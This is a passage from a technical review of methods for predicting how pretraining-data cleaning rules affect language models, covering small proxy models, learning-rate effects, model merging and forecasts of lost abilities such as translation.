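| Average of 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The improvement is partly due to an easier target. Heineman and colleagues rank the small and large models by the same measure, so the 90% for MATH means that small models could be used to predict which data would make a large model assign more probability to correct solutions, not which data would help it solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict how many problems would be solved on two mathematics tests, and their predictions stayed close to guessing even when they measured probabilities in the small models.

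On SQuAD, the ranking of datasets seems to change between the two model sizes. Noise probably doesn't explain the poor predictions, because the test's signal-to-noise ratio was among the highest at 1 billion parameters. The poor predictions matter for cleaning rules because SQuAD, like CoQA, requires short written answers, and C4's line rules may make models worse at giving them. But a gap as large as the one on CoQA, which appeared at both sizes Weber and colleagues trained, should still be visible in a small model.

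### When small models pick the wrong data

Researchers usually train proxies on every dataset with the same settings, to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change to the learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. In one example, they compared DCLM-Baseline with a version with stricter repetition limits, adapted from MassiveText's rules. The original was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

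They explain this with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the improvement on the test text is approximately

improvement = aη − bη²

The value of a depends on how closely the training text's gradient matches that of the test text, and b depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 2.0, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1.0. The first improves the model more at η = 0.01 (0.0098 against 0.0089), but the second improves it more at η = 0.2 (0.14 against 0.12).

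They therefore recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92.

Li, Fang and colleagues had concluded that improvements from better data were largely independent of the training settings. Both findings could be right if the settings mainly affect close comparisons, since most tests of a single rule are close. A lower learning rate helps to rank datasets by loss, but a model that has barely changed from its starting point may be too weak to show whether it can translate or write code.

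Other rankings change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions did better, with a loss 0.139 lower. The ranking of filters can also change with size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a 15-million-parameter model seemed likely to do better on four of the five filtered datasets than on unfiltered data, however long it trained, while large models eventually did best with no filter.

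A ranking of datasets at one small model size cannot predict whether their trends will cross at larger sizes. Magnusson and colleagues saw such trends cross often, although some of the crossings may have been noise. Since the rankings from their small models were still correct about 80% of the time, most crossings probably involved datasets with similar scores.

### Imitating an ablation by merging models

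Testing every combination of ten cleaning rules would take 1,024 training runs. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, found a way to reuse training between combinations. They start with one partly trained model and make a copy for each part of the data. After training each copy on its own part, they average the copies' parameters:

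θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

The merged model stands in for a model trained on all k parts together. A researcher can simulate removing one part by leaving the copy trained on that part out of the average, which requires no further training.

Na and colleagues divided scientific papers by field and year, and Wikipedia by topic. They compared the perplexity of merged models with that of models trained on the same combinations. The table gives the correlations on Paloma, which contains text from other sources.

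| Combination | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two parts of the scientific papers | 0.961 |
| Three parts of the scientific papers | 0.951 |
| Two Wikipedia topics | 0.993 |
| Two scientific fields of unequal size | 0.984 |
| One scientific field and one Wikipedia topic | 0.989 |

For combinations that included a whole scientific field, the field was first divided into equal parts, and a copy of the model was trained on each. The merged models were less reliable on new text from the same sources as their training data, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.95.

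Merged models with 130 million parameters also predicted the results of ordinarily trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.926. Testing all 231 pairs of scientific fields would take 640 hours of processor time by merging and 2,688 by ordinary training.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why merging works. Let s be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, gₖ the starting gradient for text of kind k, Hₖ its curvature, and λₖ its share of the data. Then

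mixed training ≈ start − s Σ λₖgₖ + (s²/2) Σ λₖλⱼHₖgⱼ

merging ≈ start − s Σ λₖgₖ + (s²/2) Σ λₖHₖgₖ

Merging copies of a model trained on different kinds of text gives the same main terms as training one model on the mixture, but it leaves out how learning from one kind of text changes what the model learns from another. The difference grows as the copies train, so they must not train for too long. In tests on mixtures for a late stage of training, Wang, Tian and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.9.

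Merging was less accurate at finding the best mixture of general text. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of general, code and mathematical data, then compared two ways of predicting how the models would rank. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual results.

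| Method | Tokens used | General tests | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained proxies | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Proxies trained for longer | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Merged models | 211 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Merged models, best quarter of mixtures only | 211 billion | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

It is fairly easy to predict that more mathematical text will improve a model's performance in mathematics. On general tests, the merged models gave no useful ranking of the best quarter of data mixtures, and the effects of a single cleaning rule may be just as hard to tell apart.

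The absolute scores of merged models are less reliable than their rankings. In the same experiment, merged models scored only 68% as high as the real models in mathematics. But on image tasks, *Merge to Mix* (2025) found that merged models were on average 6.3% more accurate than models trained on the combined data. So a low translation score from a merged model would be weak evidence about how well a real one would translate.

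To apply merging to cleaning rules, a developer could train one copy of the model on the pages that pass every rule and one more copy for each rule, on the pages that rule removes. With ten rules, eleven copies would cover all 1,024 combinations of rules, provided that no page failed more than one rule. No published study appears to have tried this. Na and colleagues compared only merged models with the same number of parts, but testing a rule this way would require comparing two merged models when one has an extra part.

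If the shared starting model has already trained on translations, every copy may be able to translate, even those that represent the filtered data. The copies must also share a tokenizer, so merging cannot imitate a rule that changes the vocabulary, as C4's bracket rule may have done.

### Forecasting a particular quirk

Most of this evidence concerns average scores or rankings of datasets, rather than whether a model will lose a particular ability and how badly. Predicting such a loss is easier in one way, because the effect can be large. For example, translation scores dropped sharply when Shao and colleagues removed bilingual pages.

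Choosing what to test is difficult. HellaSwag scores in the same experiment barely moved, so a developer relying on them would have seen no problem. The main score in *DataDecide* averages ten English multiple-choice tests, and the benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb are similarly narrow. Loss on general text is no safer, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that a small model's loss is a poor guide to benchmark performance.

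Counting the text a rule removes can help a developer choose a better test. If the rule removes translations, the developer can train two small models, with and without the rule, and test both on translation. This should show whether the rule does harm, but the effect on a larger model may be much smaller, as it was in Briakou and colleagues' experiment. Testing small models of several sizes would at least show whether the harm shrinks as models grow.

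The best evidence that a specific fault can be predicted from data alone comes from Land and Bartolo, who found that token counts in OLMo's training data closely matched signs of under-training. They made this comparison after training, but the counts were available beforehand. Evidence about skills is more limited. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers in small models and could predict with about 80% accuracy which of two datasets would produce better code, but this method ranks whole datasets and doesn't forecast the effect of a single rule.

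*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to forecast unwanted behavior without training. The method summarizes how a candidate dataset affects an existing model's internal activity, adds this summary to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and measures how often the unwanted behavior appears. It is designed to predict what a model would learn from new text. Predicting a cleaning rule's effect requires knowing what a model would fail to learn once text is removed, and an existing model may already have learned that skill.

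Even a correct forecast for the pretrained model may not hold for the finished one. Later training can supply what a rule removed, much as adding table pages in the last stage made Li, Gardner and colleagues' model far better at reading tables. Matlin and colleagues argue more generally that a text's value depends on what the model has already learned, so the result of a test at one stage may not apply at another.

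Post-training can also hide a difference without removing its cause. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training more than halved the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on one set of questions. The smaller gap doesn't show whether the models became more alike or only learned to give similar answers. Later training had no effect on T5's missing brackets until someone changed the vocabulary.
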